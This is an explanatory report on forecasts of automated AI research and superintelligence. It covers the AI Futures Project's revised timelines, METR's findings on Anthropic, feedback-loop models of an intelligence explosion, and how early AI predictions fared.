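The Project became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder. Its authors thought 2027 or 2028 was about the most likely time, but their median dates were later because their forecasts had a long tail of slow outcomes. The timelines model behind the scenario gave Lifland a median of December 2028, but he distrusted the model and chose 2030.

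The table gives the authors' median dates since then, after they had adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
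| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The later dates of December 2025 came mostly from repairs to the model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
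| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's compute and workforce | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research, alongside labour | 1 year |

The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever, an assumption its authors had not realised they were making. Cotra's calculation showed that faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the pace falls back. The authors also found a bug in how the old model estimated AI's contribution between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder.

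Several newspapers reported that the new model moved the forecast much later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says these reports contained substantial errors. Some compared the most likely date in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and several mistook results based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's opinion.

In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. By April, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple calculation with time horizons,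 these two changes make the date about two years earlier. Lifland, who had already moved his December forecast earlier, to early 2032, cut his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months.

By August the two new stand-ins had made little difference overall, though Kokotajlo's median moved forward by several months. He based his date mostly on the model, then subtracted a month because of another method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the world was moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. An objection published in Second Thoughts was that an earlier version of this comparison relied heavily on benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

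Lifland again chose a later date than his model's, for the same reasons as in December. Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The medians don't show how uncertain all three were. Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo's range for the same probabilities was narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

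METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecasters' minds within a week. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's settings, which produced the fastest progress of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group estimated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Lifland had not expected even an automated coder until 2030.

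### The calculations behind the November forecast

The team tried several methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the researcher speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
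| Extend the growth in how much each index point adds to AI's contribution | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these calculations leave out any further speedup from AI, so their dates should be too late if the feedback loop is real. The figures staff report may be too high, which would make the second date too early.

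The February date comes from discarding every simulated future in which AI's contribution in November was far from 1.7. The remaining futures tend to start with AI that already has the research taste of a median human researcher, and progress is fast from there. Also requiring a contribution of 1.2 in May 2026 left futures with slower growth, which made the date later.

This way of updating is reasonable if the model is roughly right. But when a model gives less than a 4% chance to something that then seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match are then a poor guide to what comes next. The measurement may also be wrong. If Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI's contribution is 1.24-fold. The authors looked for the fault in their model but could not reach strong conclusions. They published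 quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and said the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusion.

### Other routes to a date

Forecasters can get a date by simply extrapolating Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude "leads". That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, an average of five percentage points a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% in November 2027. New technologies more often spread along an S-shaped curve, slow at both ends and fast in the middle. A logistic curve of this kind, drawn through the same two figures, passes 90% as early as January 2027.

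Two data points are too few to favour either curve, and both curves assume that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the curve implies. Those tasks probably include choosing the direction of research, where evidence of AI's ability is weakest. Work that Claude "leads" still has high-level human supervision, so even a share of 100% would not show that the company could do without its researchers. Still, the share is close to what forecasters want to know. Sarma and colleagues suggest that policymakers who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

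Jack Clark of Anthropic based his dates on many benchmarks together, which protects him against a fault in any one of them. But he has no formula for turning the scores into a date, so another reader could accept all of his evidence and choose 2032 instead of 2028. It's also possible for a model to score 95% on every available test and still lack a skill that nobody knows how to test.

Cotra starts from the current pace of progress and asks what happens if it compounds. Suppose AI doubles the pace each time its capabilities advance by what used to be two years' worth of progress. Anthropic is now moving at about twice its old pace, so the next two years' worth takes 12 months. The following two years' worth takes six months, the next three, and so on, and the endless series adds up to 24 months. If the pace instead doubles with every year's worth of progress, the total is 12 months, in line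 with her "naive" conclusion that superintelligence is less than a year away.

This arithmetic is only an illustration, but it shows why small differences in the assumptions matter so much. If each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the one before, the pace doubles every 12 months, which is very fast but never explosive. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a similar argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Both analyses came out before METR's report, which suggests a stronger loop than Naam expected, at least at one company.

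In an older method, forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to match the human brain, or to train something like it, and predict human-level AI for the year when a company can afford that much. Later models of this type added AI's contribution to research. Tom Davidson's originally gave 2040, but with newer figures for compute and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The AI Futures Project prefers benchmarks because it thinks they now provide better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

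### Is faster-than-exponential growth a fair assumption?

A steepening curve can produce an early date almost by itself. Suppose that the time horizon takes four months to double and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. At a constant four months per doubling, the horizon would take 43 months just to grow from 1 hour 10 minutes to a year.

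The 40 months do not depend on the starting horizon, so models that could manage only one-minute tasks today would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as models that could manage eight-hour tasks. Forecasters who use this curve have therefore largely set the date before looking at what current models can do.

In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the *AI 2027* timelines model in detail, including its case for faster-than-exponential growth, and its authors accepted several of his points. They apologised for posting a graph on social media that did not closely represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped one argument for faster-than-exponential growth, based on the gap between companies' internal and public models. They also accepted that one version of the model perhaps should not use RE-Bench, because its forecast of when AI would master those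 tasks was inconsistent with the trend in time horizons. They agreed that they had guessed the highest score AI could reach on RE-Bench, but thought a guess was better than fitting no curve at all.

The argument that horizons must eventually become infinite is sound under Kokotajlo's interpretation of a horizon, but it doesn't show that the steepening will begin before 2030. The trend has steepened since 2024, but in December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, which the theory doesn't predict. The switch to coding speed-up partly addresses this criticism, since an ordinary exponential in the gain already gives a date in 2028.

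### Tasks, thresholds and the redacted report

A benchmark trend is more useful for forecasting automated research when its tasks resemble research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's suite; he had expected it to be four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of progress and a factor of three to about six, so the choice of tasks can move a forecast by nearly two years.

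Naam believes that the gap between benchmarks and real work is far larger than that and still growing, which would make dates based on METR's trend much too early. Greenblatt doesn't think the gap is growing rapidly. If it stays constant, real work follows the same trend a few months behind, so whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is now.

Two forecasters can also agree about every future benchmark score and still give very different dates. Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but it points out that someone might expect it later only because they think benchmarks reveal less about real ability. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, an AI company. New benchmark results are unlikely to settle such a dispute, and evidence about useful work inside the laboratories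 would help more.

Thresholds are open to a similar objection. When Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, no experiment had shown that a year was enough. He made that judgement because a new model seemed very capable, but the faster trend in his forecast already included the same improvement. Counting it twice may have been right, since a model can be more useful at a given horizon than he had expected. But a forecaster who lowers the threshold whenever progress is fast will tend to overreact to short-term gains.

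The November dates have a different weakness because they rely mainly on one report whose most informative evidence is not public. Cotra, whose own extrapolation also uses the report, told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks people who changed their minds, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

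Several of the team's November methods also use data from Anthropic, in METR's estimate, the staff polls or the company's ratings of Claude's work. If Anthropic is unusual, or was only catching up with OpenAI, most of the dates in the table are too early for the same reason. A forecaster could get a more reliable date, probably a later one, by repeating the calculations with OpenAI's records of completed tasks.

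Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test influential AI forecasting models of this kind as thoroughly as climate models, by challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with events. The AI Futures Project makes this easier than most forecasters do by publishing its model, explaining its errors and letting anyone change the settings. Its dates have moved by years in both directions since April 2025, which suggests that no single date deserves much confidence.

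### What a pause does to a date

Since August 2026, the Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody holding companies back. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none, so those dates are somewhat ambiguous.

If every leading company stopped all AI research for three months, the date would be about three months later. A lasting slowdown has a larger effect, since halving the speed at which the gain from AI grows would turn the 16 months in the worked example into 32. If the slowdown began after a feedback loop was under way, each month of delay would postpone far more progress than it would today.

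Most pauses are narrower. A company that stops training its largest models can still let researchers test ideas in small experiments, perhaps on chips the pause has freed. These ideas do not improve the company's AI until it trains a model that uses them. The pause therefore interrupts the feedback loop, but some of the lost progress returns when training restarts. The August version of the model simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly so that the authors can estimate the effect of policies that limit compute.

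A pause by one company may hardly change when the industry automates AI research. If the leader is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months, the rival gets there first, about four months later than the leader would have. A joint slowdown like the one Amodei called for would avoid this, provided that the companies could check on one another.

Pauses also make forecasts harder to test. The AI Futures Project published its November dates alongside a plea for companies to stop or slow down, so the forecast could help cause the slowdown it assumes will not happen. If 2028 begins without a superhuman AI researcher, people will disagree about whether the model was wrong or the companies held back. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which companies slowed down, for how long, and whether they stopped experiments as well as large training runs.

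## Would automated research lead to superintelligence within a few years?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, quote this passage as an early source of the idea they test.

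Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy compares machine design to chess, where more computing power brings diminishing returns. If a machine's rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the central question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also noted that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally.

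In most of the formal models that economists and forecasters have since built, AI that could do all AI research would speed up progress considerably at first. On current evidence, there is a roughly even chance that the pace would then keep rising without more chips or people.

### How the loop works

In the modern version of the argument, the number of chips usually stays fixed and only software improves. Software here includes algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Better software makes AI more capable or reduces the computing power it needs, so the same chips can do more research, which leads to better software. AI could also improve chips, but chip factories take years to build, whereas a laboratory can start using a better model almost immediately.

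Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with a laboratory that has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

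They summarise this contest in one number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research done on AI software makes the software four times as good.

The formula for the length of each doubling follows from the definition. One doubling of software multiplies cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so the time needed is half of that:

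length of each doubling compared with the last = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

When *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, Eth and Davidson's illustrative figure for a fully automated laboratory. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good, and twenty make it about a million times as good.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
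|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 85 years | 87,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 91 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate an automated laboratory from superintelligence. The number matters a great deal if *r* is below 1, but hardly at all if *r* is above 1, because the later doublings then take almost no time. Eventually *r* must fall, since a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit lies just above human ability.

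### What is r for AI research?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on analyses by Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured how much the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy had fallen, and used the number of people publishing in the field to measure effort.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
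|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the most relevant field in the table, and its 90% range for *r* is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then adjust for what the data leave out. Techniques applied after a model's main training might double *r*, and so might improvements that let AI do entirely new things. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power grew throughout the period the data cover and their scenario holds it fixed. They give a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion if the supply of chips stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

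These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move *r* across the critical value of 1. In the table of doubling times, the time falls from 85 years when *r* is 0.5 to 3.3 months when *r* is 2.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, use figures that imply an *r* of about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by early 2025. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. Analysts usually measure how much less computing power today's algorithms need to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new model. That amount might be enormous, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. They are right that the usual measure misses something,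 but theirs is much harder to apply, so their higher figure rests mostly on intuition.

### How AI 2027 turns decades into months

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast of April 2025 starts with a superhuman coder and assumes that training compute stops growing. They estimate how long people without AI would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress, as opposed to the work of individual researchers.

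| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Median time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance that it takes no time | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 2 months |
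| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Take the step that needs 19 years of human work. At a constant speed-up of 25 it would take nine months. But AI keeps improving along the way, and by the end of the step the speed-up is 250. If the speed-up rises by the same proportion with each year of human work completed, the time needed is

19/25 × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years

That is just under four months, in line with their simulation. The average speed-up over the step is about 64.

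To get 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches a median researcher at a leading company. They guess that people would need another five years to take AI from there to the level of the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. They define a superintelligent AI researcher as two more jumps of that size away, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19 years. If the first jump took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years.

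The speed-ups have equally thin support:

- The 5 comes from guesses about how much a superhuman coder would save by such means as catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters rejected as too high.
- The 25 comes from two rough methods that gave 26 and 24. One uses informal polls on Twitter and Slack about working with less compute, and the other uses the five interviews that Forethought published.
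- The 250 rests on a survey of eight friends of the forecasters who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there.
- The 2,000 extends the same reasoning to superintelligence, with a discount because returns should fall.

Replacing the 19 years with 60 lengthens the step from four months to 11. Lowering the initial speed-up from 25 to 8, Forethought's median for full automation, has about the same effect if the speed-up still grows tenfold during the step. But if a shortage of chips kept algorithmic progress from ever more than doubling in speed, the 19 years of work would take nine and a half years. The forecast that the step will take months therefore depends less on exactly how long the work would take humans alone than on whether researchers can get around a shortage of chips.

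Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that they relied substantially on intuition, and they replaced this model in December 2025. Three professional forecasters they consulted put the median for the 19-year step at one year instead of four months.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half?

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues published the most prominent recent statement of the case, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they think preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

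They first estimate how much labour automation would supply. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow for the true number being ten times higher or lower, and assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

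They then use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval extends below 1. The calculation uses two averages from the same work, λ = 1.40, which describes how much faster research goes with more labour, and β = 1.01, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^(λ − β), or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress is ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total if the first takes 4.5 months.

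The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- AI already does all AI research when the 17 months begin.
- Neither compute nor data holds back progress.
- Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour.
- Returns do not worsen along the way.
- The first doubling takes as long as a doubling takes today.

The last assumption is cautious, since a laboratory that had just gained millions of AI researchers would presumably start faster. The other assumptions may make the acceleration faster than it would really be.

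λ also looks too high. It implies that twice the labour produces 2.6 times as much progress per month, although the authors warn that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. With λ at 0.5, which allows for heavy duplication, it would take nearly four years. The acceleration still happens in each case because *r* is above 1.

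Most of the predicted progress comes at the end. The first 17 months contain about 38 months of software progress at today's rate, which is fast but conceivable. The equation then reaches infinity about two months later. The authors accept that this is impossible and that the model breaks down at extremes. Economists have tested such models on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so even the growth predicted for the earlier months is far outside the range of the evidence.

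### Is the loop strong enough today?

In a paper dated 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop of AI improving itself is "not currently strong enough" for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labour or training compute, though the loop seems to be strengthening.

Their calculation follows one cycle of the feedback loop. In their data, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both tripled each year, so they assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort again, so each point must increase research effort by about 15%.

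To estimate the actual gain, they take the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spread it over 16 points of progress since early 2025, which gives 9% per point. One pass through the loop then raises research effort by about half instead of doubling it. On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

Both sides of this comparison could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was 1.55, as Greenblatt guessed, each point adds less than 3%, and the loop is more than five times too weak to sustain itself. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The finding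 is therefore too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining loop or to show that one is near.

Naam, also writing in September 2026, estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a similar shortfall with Greenblatt's low estimate of the productivity gain, so the two papers may differ partly because they make different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. Naam expects AI to improve itself autonomously eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that in Anthropic's data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none autonomously.

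All of these arguments predate METR's November report on Anthropic. Eth and Davidson published in March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2025, and the other three papers came out in September 2026. METR's findings weaken any claim that AI has little effect on the pace of progress. They do not show that the loop sustains itself, because a company can double its pace while relying on a growing supply of chips and staff.

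The newer staff polls allow a rough update of the 9% figure. Reported productivity at Anthropic tripled from 4 in March 2026 to 12 in October. Those seven months correspond to about 17 points at the recent slope of Anthropic's own index, which implies a gain of 7% per point, or about nine points at the slower rate of Epoch's public index, which implies 13%. Both figures are below the 15% threshold, and they are probably overestimates because staff tend to overstate their gains and faster staff do not supply more compute. On this evidence, the loop at Anthropic was powerful by October but not clearly able to sustain itself.

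### Chips, training time and data

The simple model misses part of the objection about experiment compute, which is that useful experiments may have to grow along with frontier models. Eth and Davidson argue that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with fixed chips could run more of them. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But the same progress also lets the laboratory train a more powerful frontier model. If useful experiments have to keep pace with that model, their growth cancels the reduction in compute, and the laboratory can run no more of them than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that the limited data available would then rule out a software-driven explosion, but they do not know whether experiments have to grow in this way.

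Some algorithms, such as the transformer, also bring large gains when training compute is high but relatively small gains when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough compute to take advantage of them. Automated researchers could then produce many excellent ideas but have to wait for more chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a more hopeful explanation, that researchers found algorithms suited to large scales because companies kept buying more chips. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

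The supply of chips will probably keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI earns money that pays for more chips. This growth makes rapid progress more likely than the fixed-chip models imply. But progress that relies on more chips is also easier for outsiders to slow down, because data centres need power, capital and local consent. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

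Training time is a separate limit. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months. At that pace, a company could not train dozens of generations in a year, however good its researchers were. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. After a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. Companies can also improve a model after its main training. Davidson estimates that the need to retrain makes the transition from automated research to superhuman AI up to three times as long.

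Ord (2026) concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next falls rapidly towards zero. Progress can still be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If each generation took three months, and four successive generations brought one, two, four and eight doublings, software would improve more than 30,000-fold in a year, although growth in this model never becomes infinite. Training time is therefore a good reason to reject the most extreme curves but a weak reason to expect slow progress.

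Data could be a firmer limit in some fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Companies have partly replaced this text with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result, but it is less suited to choosing research directions.

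Any part of research that AI cannot do or improve could also hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, each using half of the total compute. If AI cut the compute for one of them to zero, the whole would become only twice as efficient. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a cruder version of this objection, that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the speed-up to tenfold if AI cannot help with it. They point out that an AI with much better judgement could choose experiments worth several times as much, even if each took as long to carry out as before. This is a good answer if AI's research taste can become far better than humans', which the forecast needs to establish.

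### Superintelligence without an explosion

A laboratory could still make several years' worth of progress in one year if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which *r* is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Progress slows from the start, but the first year still brings about 30 doublings, or five years' worth of progress at the recent rate. The second year brings about one and a half years' worth, and the third about one. This laboratory would reach superintelligence within a year if that required five years of ordinary progress beyond automated research, but the burst would not be enough if it required 20. With a first doubling of one month and an *r* of 0.7, the first year's gain is only about thirtyfold, similar to what AI companies achieve today while also buying more chips.

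The size of the first jump therefore matters as much as the strength of the loop. It depends on how much a sudden abundance of labour can achieve with the same chips, which Forethought estimated at anywhere from 2 to 32.

Superintelligence also requires more than skill at AI research, because by definition it covers every cognitive task. A feedback loop in AI research needs only the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate these narrow skills from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and think the narrow skills are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI could then improve extremely fast at software, mathematics and games but slowly at messier work. Naam similarly expects narrow superintelligence in fields where computers can check the answers, and thinks it has already arrived in games.

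Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much more to carry over. They guess that going from superintelligence at AI research to superintelligence at everything takes about half as much improvement as going from the best human researcher to superintelligence at AI research. They think many of the AI's research skills should transfer to other fields, especially if developers train it in environments designed to teach general skills. This is plausible for work that a computer can simulate. But in biology, as Chan, Winter and colleagues note, feedback is slower, noisier or more expensive, and a better learning algorithm would reduce the number of experiments needed without making cells grow faster.

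METR's November 2026 tests showed the same unevenness on a small scale. Models could finish a week's worth of well-defined work but could not design a useful evaluation. If that gap persists as models improve, automated research could produce AI that is superhuman at engineering AI systems years before it produces superintelligence. If better algorithms let models learn from far fewer examples, the gap could close quickly, and forecasts of a year or two would be much more reasonable.

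## How did forecasts of automation made before 2021 fare?

The best-known forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s put human-level AI many decades too early. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2016 forecast specific tasks more accurately, but AI could do several language and coding tasks sooner than they expected, and some tasks in games and robotics later. Those asked about their own job thought machines would need about a century to take it over.

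### The early optimists

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four ten-year predictions in a 1957 talk, which they published the following year. They expected that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", that a computer would prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the predictions.

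The chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem prediction is harder to date because people disagree about what counts as important, but the surge of mathematical results that Christiano described came nearly sixty years after the deadline. Most theories in psychology are still not computer programs. Simon had based his confidence on successful programs that he admitted were "still very few", including one that could tell the letter O from the letter A and another that could find proofs of theorems.

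Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many early forecasts to their original texts. The table lists some of the forecasts in Muehlhauser (2016), *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* None of these came true on time. Three are by I. J. Good, who gave dates for his intelligence explosion as well as an argument for it.

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Due |
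|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A useful artificial brain that can design a better one | 1972–1989 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work that people can | 1980 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines bring about an explosion in science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984–2004 |

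In 1962 Good thought the intelligence explosion was 16 years away, and in 1970 he thought the machine that would set it off was 24 years away.

People often quote Simon's prediction, from his 1965 book *The shape of automation for men and management*, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980, but he did not predict the end of human work. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face.

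Minsky may never have made his most famous prediction. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quotes him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which would then educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. Minsky denied the quotation at the time and later called it "made up". A scientist who worked on the robot in the article said that Darrach had described demonstrations he never saw, and the article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, giving it as "Ronald". Minsky's 1967 prediction is better evidence of what he thought, because he wrote it himself.

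Many computer scientists were less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Some respondents had probably become more cautious after the disappointments of the 1960s, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already sceptical in 1961. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own. That description fits today's neural networks fairly well, although they run on ordinary digital chips.

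At the same event, Minsky said an IBM 704 might need only more memory to be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine. Muehlhauser thinks anyone who had studied the field for more than 40 hours would probably have sided with Shannon, though he admits this is easier to believe in hindsight.

### Forecasts based on computing power

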